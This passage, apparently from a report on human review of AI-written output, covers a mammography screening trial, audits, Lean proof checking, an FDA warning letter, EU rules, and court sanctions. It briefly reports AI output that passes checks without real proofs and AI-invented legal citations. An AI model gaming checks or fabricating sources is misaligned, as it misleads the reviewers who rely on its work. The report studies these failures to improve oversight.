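The best evidence on how routing affects outcomes comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

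Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in The Lancet in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening. These cancers are the closest equivalent to escaped errors, and counting them took two years of follow-up.

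| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that radiologists had 44% less reading to do and that screening found 29% more cancers. The announcement's full headline also includes "Fewer missed cancer cases", based on 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.41). The trial does show that AI support was not much worse than two radiologists. The true rate of interval cancers could plausibly be from 35% lower to 18% higher, which is within the researchers' preset limit of 20% higher.

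The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant but should be interpreted with care. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. Although AI-supported screening found about 76 more cancers, only 11 fewer appeared over the next two years. Most of the additional cancers would presumably have been found after that period or never have caused symptoms.

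The MASAI trial supports having one reader instead of two for low-risk cases, but not skipping human review, since a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. It also can't separate the benefit of assigning readers by risk from the benefit of the AI's marks on the images. A hospital where one doctor signs each discharge summary has no second reader to remove, but it could have a second doctor read the riskiest summaries.

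A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers miss the same errors. If a second doctor in the worked example were as inattentive as the first and their misses were independent, 7.4 errors would go undetected instead of 9.4, and the harm would fall from 41.4 to 33. Having one doctor focus on omissions and judgement would reduce the harm to 16.4 with half the staff. The two doctors' misses probably wouldn't be independent, because both would find it hard to notice that a culture result is missing from the page.

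Several opinions can help more when everyone can see the evidence but it is hard to judge. On the 280 doubtful sentences in the Google DeepMind study, individual workers with evidence were right 75.1% of the time, while the majority verdict was right 84.5%.

### Auditing what passed

With any form of routing, the hospital also has to find out what is wrong with the items nobody reviewed, which it can do by having someone examine a random sample of them. SNAP already works this way. Each month, every state draws a random sample of cases, and auditors review the files, interview the households again and collect new information. They can then find a job that the applicant never mentioned, which no check of the original file would reveal.

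For discharge summaries, the equivalent would be a doctor reading the whole record without having seen the draft's links. An auditor who only followed the links would mostly find the kind of error the software already checks for.

An audit mainly measures errors instead of preventing them. If a hospital examines 5% of the unreviewed items at random, it should expect to find at most 5% of their errors. An audit also needs a fairly large sample. If auditors find four errors in 400 claims, the estimated error rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 0.3% and 2.5%. A sample of that size is enough to detect a check that has stopped working, but not a small decline in a check's accuracy.

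Audits can also test whether confidence scores are calibrated. If the software assigns 98% confidence to a group of claims and auditors find that 6% are wrong, the hospital should send more such claims to a human reviewer.

### Deciding first and dividing the work

A reviewer can also form a view before seeing the output. Jain and colleagues cite research by Buçinca and colleagues, which found that making people decide before seeing an AI's advice could reduce over-reliance. The physicians in the false-reliance study also answered first, but that didn't fully protect them.

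For a discharge summary, the doctor could list just the diagnoses, drug changes, follow-up and pending results instead of writing the whole letter. Software could then compare the list with the draft and show the differences. The doctor would lose some of the time that AI was meant to save, but would spend it on the errors that software is worst at finding.

Some software projects apply this idea more strictly. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) describes one that turns mathematical results into a form a computer can check. Two people other than the author must approve the exact wording of each statement before anyone writes its proof, so the prover can't quietly change the statement to fit the proof.

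Another option is to have different people check facts and judgement. A pharmacist could confirm the drugs and doses while the doctor considers whether the plan suits the patient. This would free the doctor from routine comparisons. But both may miss an error that falls between their jobs. The pharmacist might confirm that 5 mg of apixaban matches the chart and leave the choice of dose to the doctor, who assumes the pharmacist has dealt with it. Someone has to be responsible for each kind of error, including omissions.

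Railway engineers already divide the work between software and people in this way. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) describes checks on data for the European Train Control System, which supervises train movements. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, determines whether the data meet each of 82 formal rules. People review any text from a language model that could affect the solver's result or how engineers interpret it. The company behind the process already required an engineer other than the designer to review each rule, and the proposal extends this requirement to AI-written material. The paper gives no figures for errors caught, so it shows that the arrangement is practical but not how much it helps.

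### When software settles correctness

In formal mathematics, s can be almost zero. Mathematicians write a proof as code in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows the rules of logic. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. No reviewer could read it all, but mathematicians and programmers confirmed the proof within about a day.

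The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how people and software checked Alpöge's proof. Experts had already carefully vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly the statement in Mathlib, and several proof checkers confirmed that the proof was valid.

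They used several checkers because checkers can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports a brief spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers during 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. Breitner's own checker, con-leche, has a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

Once a proof is known to be correct, the main question for a human reviewer is whether the code proves the right statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example of how it can fail to. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A natural way to write this in Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, so the mistake would come to light. A statement that is easier to prove than the intended one is a more dangerous mistake.

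Such mismatches are common enough to matter. OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code in October 2026, and for about 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the proof "checks in Lean" might have assumed so. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a project in which a shortcut in a definition led the checker to accept 34 of 71 tasks without a real proof.

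Omissions can get past formal checks as well. *claimcheck* (2026) describes a program that software had proved to meet the requirement that its output be in increasing order. The requirement didn't cover whether the output contained the same items as the input, so a program that discarded items could also pass. A discharge summary that makes 40 supported claims but omits the tuberculosis culture has the same flaw.

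Checking the statement is usually much less work than checking the proof, but it isn't always quick. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem that the company Axiom has proved in Lean, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Tools such as the one in *Lean Atlas* (2026) show people only the definitions that can change what a statement means. Human approval of a statement isn't always reliable. In one dataset tested in *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), experts confirmed defects in 8 of 12 statements that software had flagged, and the researchers also found defects in statements labelled correct in datasets.

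*From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) argues that the effort saved on checking each line can go to judging whether a result is significant. In the last row of the worked example, doctors likewise spend the saved time looking for omissions and exercising judgement.

Parts of a discharge summary can come close to this standard, such as a dose that software copies from the chart. But nobody has a vetted statement of everything a particular patient's summary must contain to be correct. The doctor has to work that out for each patient, whereas Mathlib's experts had to state the Riemann hypothesis correctly only once.

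### What to measure before choosing a design

The number of documents that pass through human approval says little about safety. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that such a figure doesn't show how closely people looked, how many defects escaped, or whether the review changed any decisions. To compare designs, a hospital needs these measurements, broken down by kind of error and possible harm:

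| Measurement | How to get it |
|---|---|
| Errors in the raw draft | Independent doctors compare a random sample with the full record |
| Share the software misses | Auditors look for the same errors after the checks |
| Share the reviewer misses | Auditors compare the checked output with the signed letter |
| Share of flagged errors corrected | Software logs each flag and auditors check the final text |
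| New errors | Auditors look for correct text that the software or reviewer made wrong |
| Reviewer time | Software logs time spent, including time on omissions and judgement |

Reviewers shouldn't know which letters auditors will examine, or they may read those more carefully. The hospital should also repeat the measurements after a few months, since doctors may become less careful as they get used to the software. If real errors are rare, the hospital can supplement the audits with planted ones.

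These measurements take a lot of work. In the worked example, the doctors missed five omissions and bad judgements per 25 raw drafts and eight per 25 checked outputs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, auditors would have to examine about 280 signed letters under each design, and more if errors cluster in certain patients. Counting all errors together would require fewer letters, but it would make the checked outputs look safer even if those outputs did more harm.

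## What regulators and courts expect of the person who signs

A hospital can learn from audits how many errors remain in its signed letters, but regulators and courts seldom set a limit on that number. They usually expect a qualified person to have reviewed the output, and they treat a signature as the main evidence of that review. The rules differ on how much the person must check, and on whether the signer, the employer or the software's maker is responsible if no real review took place.

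### Drug manufacturing

Every US drug manufacturer must have a quality control unit with the authority to reject products. Under the federal rule 21 CFR 211.22(c), this unit approves or rejects all procedures and specifications that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. One person must prepare and sign the master production record, which sets out how to make each batch, and a second person must independently check and sign it.

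In October 2025, inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spent three days at Purolea Cosmetics Lab in Livonia, Michigan, which made homeopathic drugs, including products for shingles and genital herpes. The FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-58* (2026), dated April 2, describes insects, filth and leaves in the building, and drugs released without testing for microbes. The quality unit had also failed to ensure that someone reviewed the batch records before release.

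The firm told the inspectors that it had used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records. It hadn't reviewed these documents to make sure they were accurate and met the manufacturing rules, which the FDA treated as a violation of 211.22(c). The inspectors also found that the firm had sold drugs without process validation, which means showing that a process reliably produces what it should. The firm replied that it hadn't known about this requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

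The validation was missing, like the tuberculosis culture in the discharge summary, so someone could have read every document the agent wrote without noticing, unless they already knew the rules. Purolea has stopped making drugs. If it starts again, the FDA wants an authorised person from the quality unit to review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". This covers advice as well as documents, and makes no exception for output that software has already checked. But a person who only clears what the agent produces may miss what it leaves out. The FDA also advises hiring a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation, which is a better safeguard against omissions.

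A warning letter states the FDA's position and isn't a court ruling. Most of Purolea's violations would have been serious without any AI. The letter doesn't create a new duty, because the quality unit would have had to approve the same procedures if an employee had written them.

EU regulators are still working on a rule specifically for AI in drug manufacturing. In July 2025 they published a draft for consultation, *Annex 22*, which they wrote with PIC/S, an international group of drug inspectorates. Under the draft, manufacturers shouldn't use large language models for critical tasks, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For other tasks, trained and qualified staff must always be responsible for making sure that a model's outputs are suitable.

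The draft allows some simpler models in critical tasks, as long as they don't change during use and always give the same output for the same input. If such a model only advises a human operator, the company may test it less thoroughly but must compensate with human review. The company must define the operator's responsibility, monitor the operator's training and performance as it would for any manual process, and keep records. For a critical process with a lightly tested model, human review may mean reviewing or testing every output.

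Under the draft, testing a model on independent data before use therefore changes the reviewer's duty. Such testing is different from running automated checks on each output. By the same logic, a hospital would have to test its checking software before letting doctors review less. The draft also requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so a company would first have to measure how well its staff do the job.

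The final text of Annex 22 may be more permissive than the draft. At a meeting in February 2026, the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) reported about 1,300 public comments on the draft and expected to publish a final version by the end of the year. According to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, the agency then began to reassess the exclusion of generative AI and organised a workshop on the annex for June and July. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, predicted that the ban might not survive. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), a guide last updated on October 19, still describes the annex as a draft, so manufacturers can use the annex to prepare but don't yet have to follow it.

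### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's general rule on human oversight applies only to systems that the law classes as high-risk. Some of these are for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. Others are part of regulated products such as medical devices. Software that only drafts letters may fall outside both groups.

*Article 14*, on the European Commission's website, requires companies that sell high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Those people must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output. The amount of oversight depends on the risk and on how independently the system acts, so good automated safeguards might justify reducing oversight, but not removing it.

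Article 14 of the EU AI Act describes what overseers must be able to do, but it doesn't generally require them to examine each output or record that they did. For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, however, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border control. The Act also requires these systems to log who confirmed each match.

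Awareness is a weak protection against automation bias. The physicians in the Pakistan trial still did worse with wrong advice, despite their training. The journal article *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on the companies that provide AI, doesn't adequately address how a system's design and the setting in which people use it can cause the bias. For example, a hospital that gives its doctors too little time can undo the software company's efforts to keep them alert. A separate provision requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't specify how much time those people must have.

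None of this applies yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Under the amended *Article 113*, Article 14 will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems for sensitive uses, and from August 2, 2028 to systems in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement mainly to delays to technical standards and national authorities. Most systems on the market by those dates will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The regulation also softened the duty to train staff. Companies must now support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee any particular level of it.

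Article 50 defines human review in more detail. Since August 2, 2026, it has required organisations to label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They can leave out the label if the text has had human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The rule covers investor information on a listed company's website, but not a discharge summary, because that isn't published.

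In guidelines issued in July, the European Commission (2026) defined human review as a deliberate examination of the content's substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. The reviewer must at least check the facts. Spell-checking, automated review and "cursory editorial approval" don't count. An article wouldn't qualify if another AI system had reviewed and edited it and a person had then only glanced over the grammar. Automated checks can presumably still help the reviewer.

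The exemption also no longer applies if an AI system makes a substantive change after a person has approved the text. A publisher should therefore have software make its corrections before human review. Software could still check for problems afterwards, but a person would have to review any substantive change it made.

Organisations don't have to keep much evidence of review. A voluntary code of practice requires signatories to have a review policy and name who is responsible, but not to document each review. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A regulator that suspected a publisher of rubber-stamping its articles might still have trouble proving it.

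### Courts

Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every filing made for a client. By signing, the lawyer certifies that the legal arguments have a proper basis, as far as a reasonable inquiry could establish. The rule is much older than language models, but it covers a citation from a chatbot in the same way as one from a junior colleague.

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 case in California, lawyers at two firms worked on a brief and none of them checked its citations. One lawyer used Google's Gemini and two legal research products, CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision, to prepare an outline, which colleagues at the other firm turned into the brief. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases didn't exist. Michael Wilner, the retired judge handling the dispute, had found the arguments persuasive and discovered the problem only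 after looking up the cases.

When Wilner asked about two of the citations, the lawyers removed them and filed a new version that still contained at least six AI errors. Wilner ordered the firms to pay about $31,000. Using specialised research tools didn't excuse the lawyers from checking the citations. Each firm may have assumed that the other had checked them.

Sometimes the person responsible for a document has had almost no chance to check it. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a brief cited authorities that AI had invented. The judge found that all three lawyers involved had broken the rules of professional conduct, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third was the local counsel, a lawyer who helps out-of-state colleagues with a case in a local court. He said he had received the brief at the last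 minute but took responsibility for its errors.

Other penalties have been heavier:

- In a New York case, a judge ended the case as a penalty for false AI citations. According to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, the lawyer also had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the AI use.
- A Florida appeals court found at least 46 AI errors in one lawyer's filings. Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that the court fined the lawyer and referred the matter to the state bar.
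- Human Resources Director's *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (2026) covers a case in which the court only suspected AI use, but still referred the lawyer for possible discipline. A lawyer who files invented cases is at fault wherever they came from.

The American Bar Association said in Formal Opinion 512, published in 2024, that lawyers must review AI output before filing for wrong citations, misstatements of law or fact, misleading arguments, and any failure to include a controlling precedent. Confirming the citations already in the brief isn't enough, because that won't reveal a missing precedent.

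The opinion also allows prior testing to reduce how much a lawyer has to check in some cases. A lawyer who has compared a tool's summaries with a sample of contracts and found them accurate may not need to read every contract in a large set. The draft Annex 22 takes a similar approach. But the opinion doesn't extend this to court filings, where the lawyer still has to check the authorities.

Some judges require lawyers to certify that they have checked any AI-written text. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered such a rule but decided against it in 2024. A certificate may remind a lawyer to check, but a lawyer who signs a brief without reading the cases can also sign the certificate without checking.

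Courts can find out more easily than hospitals whether a review took place, because opposing lawyers have a reason to look up every citation. A citation to a case that doesn't exist is strong evidence that nobody looked it up. A basic check that each case exists would catch this error before filing. A lack of review is harder to prove when the case is real but doesn't support the argument, because the lawyer may have read it and misjudged it.

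### Medicine

Doctors have no equivalent of an opposing lawyer to check their documents, and the family doctor who receives a discharge summary usually can't compare it with the full hospital record. Official guidance mostly places responsibility on the clinician who signs or sends the document. In 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, advised that doctors are ultimately responsible for their use of AI and should be ready to explain why they followed or rejected its output.

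Clinicians may not be the only ones who have to answer for an error. In its 2025 guidance on AI scribes, NHS England told organisations to make sure staff review the output before acting on it, and warned that the organisations themselves could still be liable for claims. This shared responsibility matters if a badly chosen product or an impossible workload caused the error.

The usual record of review is a signature. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, requires clinicians who use a scribe, human or AI, to sign the entry, but not to record who or what wrote it. A note can therefore meet the requirement without showing that AI was involved or what the clinician checked.

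California has a rule similar to Article 50. Since January 2025, hospitals and clinics there have had to add a disclaimer to AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical information, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. The physicians in Biro's experiment reviewed every draft and missed two thirds of the planted errors. Under a rule like California's, patients could have received those errors without a disclaimer.

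None of this guidance reduces the clinician's duty when software has already checked the draft. If a hospital tells its doctors they may skip claims marked "supported", the doctor who signs is probably still responsible for those claims. A hospital that wants doctors to rely on automated checks should say so in writing and accept responsibility for the checks' errors.

### Does requiring a reviewer make people safer?

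Critics argue that rules like these can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people generally can't provide this oversight, so the policies create a false sense of security and help agencies justify using faulty tools. He said the policies also let agencies and software companies shift responsibility to front-line staff.

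Green proposed that institutions should have to justify an algorithm before using it. An agency would show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and present evidence that people can oversee it as planned, and the public would have a chance to review this case. A hospital could apply the same principle by measuring how many errors its doctors catch in AI-written summaries before relying on their review.

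Human review is easier to defend against this criticism when the reviewer can compare a claim with evidence, as a doctor can with the apixaban dose, than when the output is a judgement about the future or facts are missing from the page. Many of the algorithms in this debate make predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A judge can't look up the answer, so it is hard to tell when to overrule the software.

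In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish compared the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame when the system fails, which protects the technology and its makers. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, where public accounts focused on human error although the operators had limited control over the automated systems and poor information about what was happening.

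A doctor who has to sign 20 AI-written summaries in two hours could be in a similar position. Unlike a pilot in a failing aircraft, the doctor can refuse to sign, but may have no time to write them another way. Purolea's owner is a poor example of a moral crumple zone, because the firm chose the AI agent and could have hired someone who knew the rules. The local counsel in Delaware is between these two cases, because he had little time but could have asked for more or declined to sign the brief.

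Like Tate and Yang, defenders of mandatory review argue that someone has to answer for a document and software can't. A named person can refuse to approve an output, explain the decision to a patient or a court, and lose a licence for carelessness. The risk of losing a licence also gives the person a reason to check the output.

Some lawyers still cite invented cases in their filings after several years of widely reported fines. But court reports don't show how many lawyers now check their citations because of those fines. The reports therefore suggest that holding lawyers responsible for a filing doesn't alone guarantee that they review it, but they are weaker evidence that responsibility has no effect.

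In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) warn against "carelessly placing a human in the loop" and want regulators to decide which of many possible roles the person should play. A person who is there to catch errors needs time, evidence and knowledge of the subject, while one who is there to answer for the system needs the power to change it or stop its use. A junior doctor signing letters usually doesn't have that power.

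Both sides could agree that a person with authority, time and evidence is worth having. They disagree mainly about whether institutions will provide these conditions once the law has given them someone to blame. Existing rules provide some of them. US drug manufacturers must employ enough qualified staff, and Rule 11 normally makes a law firm share responsibility for its lawyers' violations. But no rule in the four fields sets a minimum time for reviewing a document.

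The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, has addressed authority more directly. *Human review*, part of its audit guidance, recommends that reviewers be independent and able to influence senior decisions, with reporting lines written into their job descriptions. The ICO's advice on hiring also raises a problem for designs that send only doubtful cases to a person. For hiring decisions to fall outside the rules on automated decision-making, the ICO expects meaningful human involvement for every candidate, not just the high scorers. An employer that let software reject the rest unseen would not meet this standard, however carefully its recruiters reviewed the remaining applications.

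### What could show that a review took place

Institutions disagree about how much evidence a review should leave. Under the State of Oregon's guidance on documenting human review, an ordinary approval, such as signing a document or closing a ticket, is often enough. For a low-risk internal document, the reviewer scans the output and verifies the facts that would cause harm if wrong, such as names, dates and amounts. A log of who reviewed what is optional. This reduces paperwork, but the approval doesn't show whether the reviewer verified anything.

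Hospital software can record much more. The Dutch study of patient messages took its reading and writing times from ordinary computer logs, so some hospitals already have the data. But each kind of record can be misleading.

| Record | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Edits | Which claims the reviewer changed | A good draft needs few edits, and many edits concern only style |
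| Passages opened | That the evidence was on the screen | The reviewer may not have read it, and omissions have no passage |
| Time spent | That a very short review can't have covered everything | The document may have been open while the reviewer did something else |
| Results on planted errors | Whether the reviewer catches errors of that kind | Other kinds may still escape, and reviewers may recognise the test |

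Edits are probably the weakest evidence because their number seems to depend heavily on each physician's style, judging by the notes from the University of California, Davis. A hospital that required a minimum number of edits would mostly get more rewording. It would learn more by having someone check a sample of edits against the patients' records to see whether they corrected or introduced errors.

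In the experiment with the fictional AI called Theta, even people who opened a source missed most of Theta's wrong answers. A log of opened passages is therefore more useful for showing what a reviewer skipped than for showing that the review was sound. If a doctor signed the 82-year-old's summary without opening either the medication chart or the link behind the apixaban dose, the hospital would know from the log that the doctor had relied on memory or on the software.

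Logged review time can similarly rule out a full check but can't prove one. In the CSIRO experiment, people took 33 seconds on average to check an answer against three passages. At that speed, 40 claims would take 22 minutes. A doctor who knows the patient would be faster, but even ten seconds per claim comes to almost seven minutes. If the log shows 90 seconds, the doctor can't have compared every claim with its source. If it shows ten minutes, the doctor may have reviewed the summary properly or may have been doing something else.

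Planted errors come closest to measuring the review itself. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, lists "forced error" among the measures in its guideline on human oversight, probably referring to this kind of test. But a few tests can't measure one person's catch rate precisely. If a doctor catches eight out of ten planted errors, the true catch rate for such errors could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. With 40 out of 50, the range narrows to between 66% and 90%. At one planted error a week, collecting 50 results for one doctor would take about a year, though a hospital can judge a whole department much sooner.

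All of these records become less reliable once people know that managers use them. Doctors who must meet a target for reading time or opened passages can leave letters on the screen and click through the links. If doctors must list the diagnoses, drug changes and pending results before seeing the draft, they have nothing to copy yet, so the list is harder to fake. The list also shows whether the doctor thought about possible omissions, which a log of clicks cannot. A doctor could still write it carelessly, and it covers only the items the hospital asks for.

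The hospital should also record the conditions under which the doctor worked, including how many letters the doctor had to sign that day, how much time the rota allowed for them, and which claims the software had marked as supported. Otherwise, if a patient comes to harm, a log showing that the doctor spent 40 seconds on the letter makes the doctor look careless. With the fuller record, an investigator could tell whether the doctor ignored the evidence or had no time to read it.
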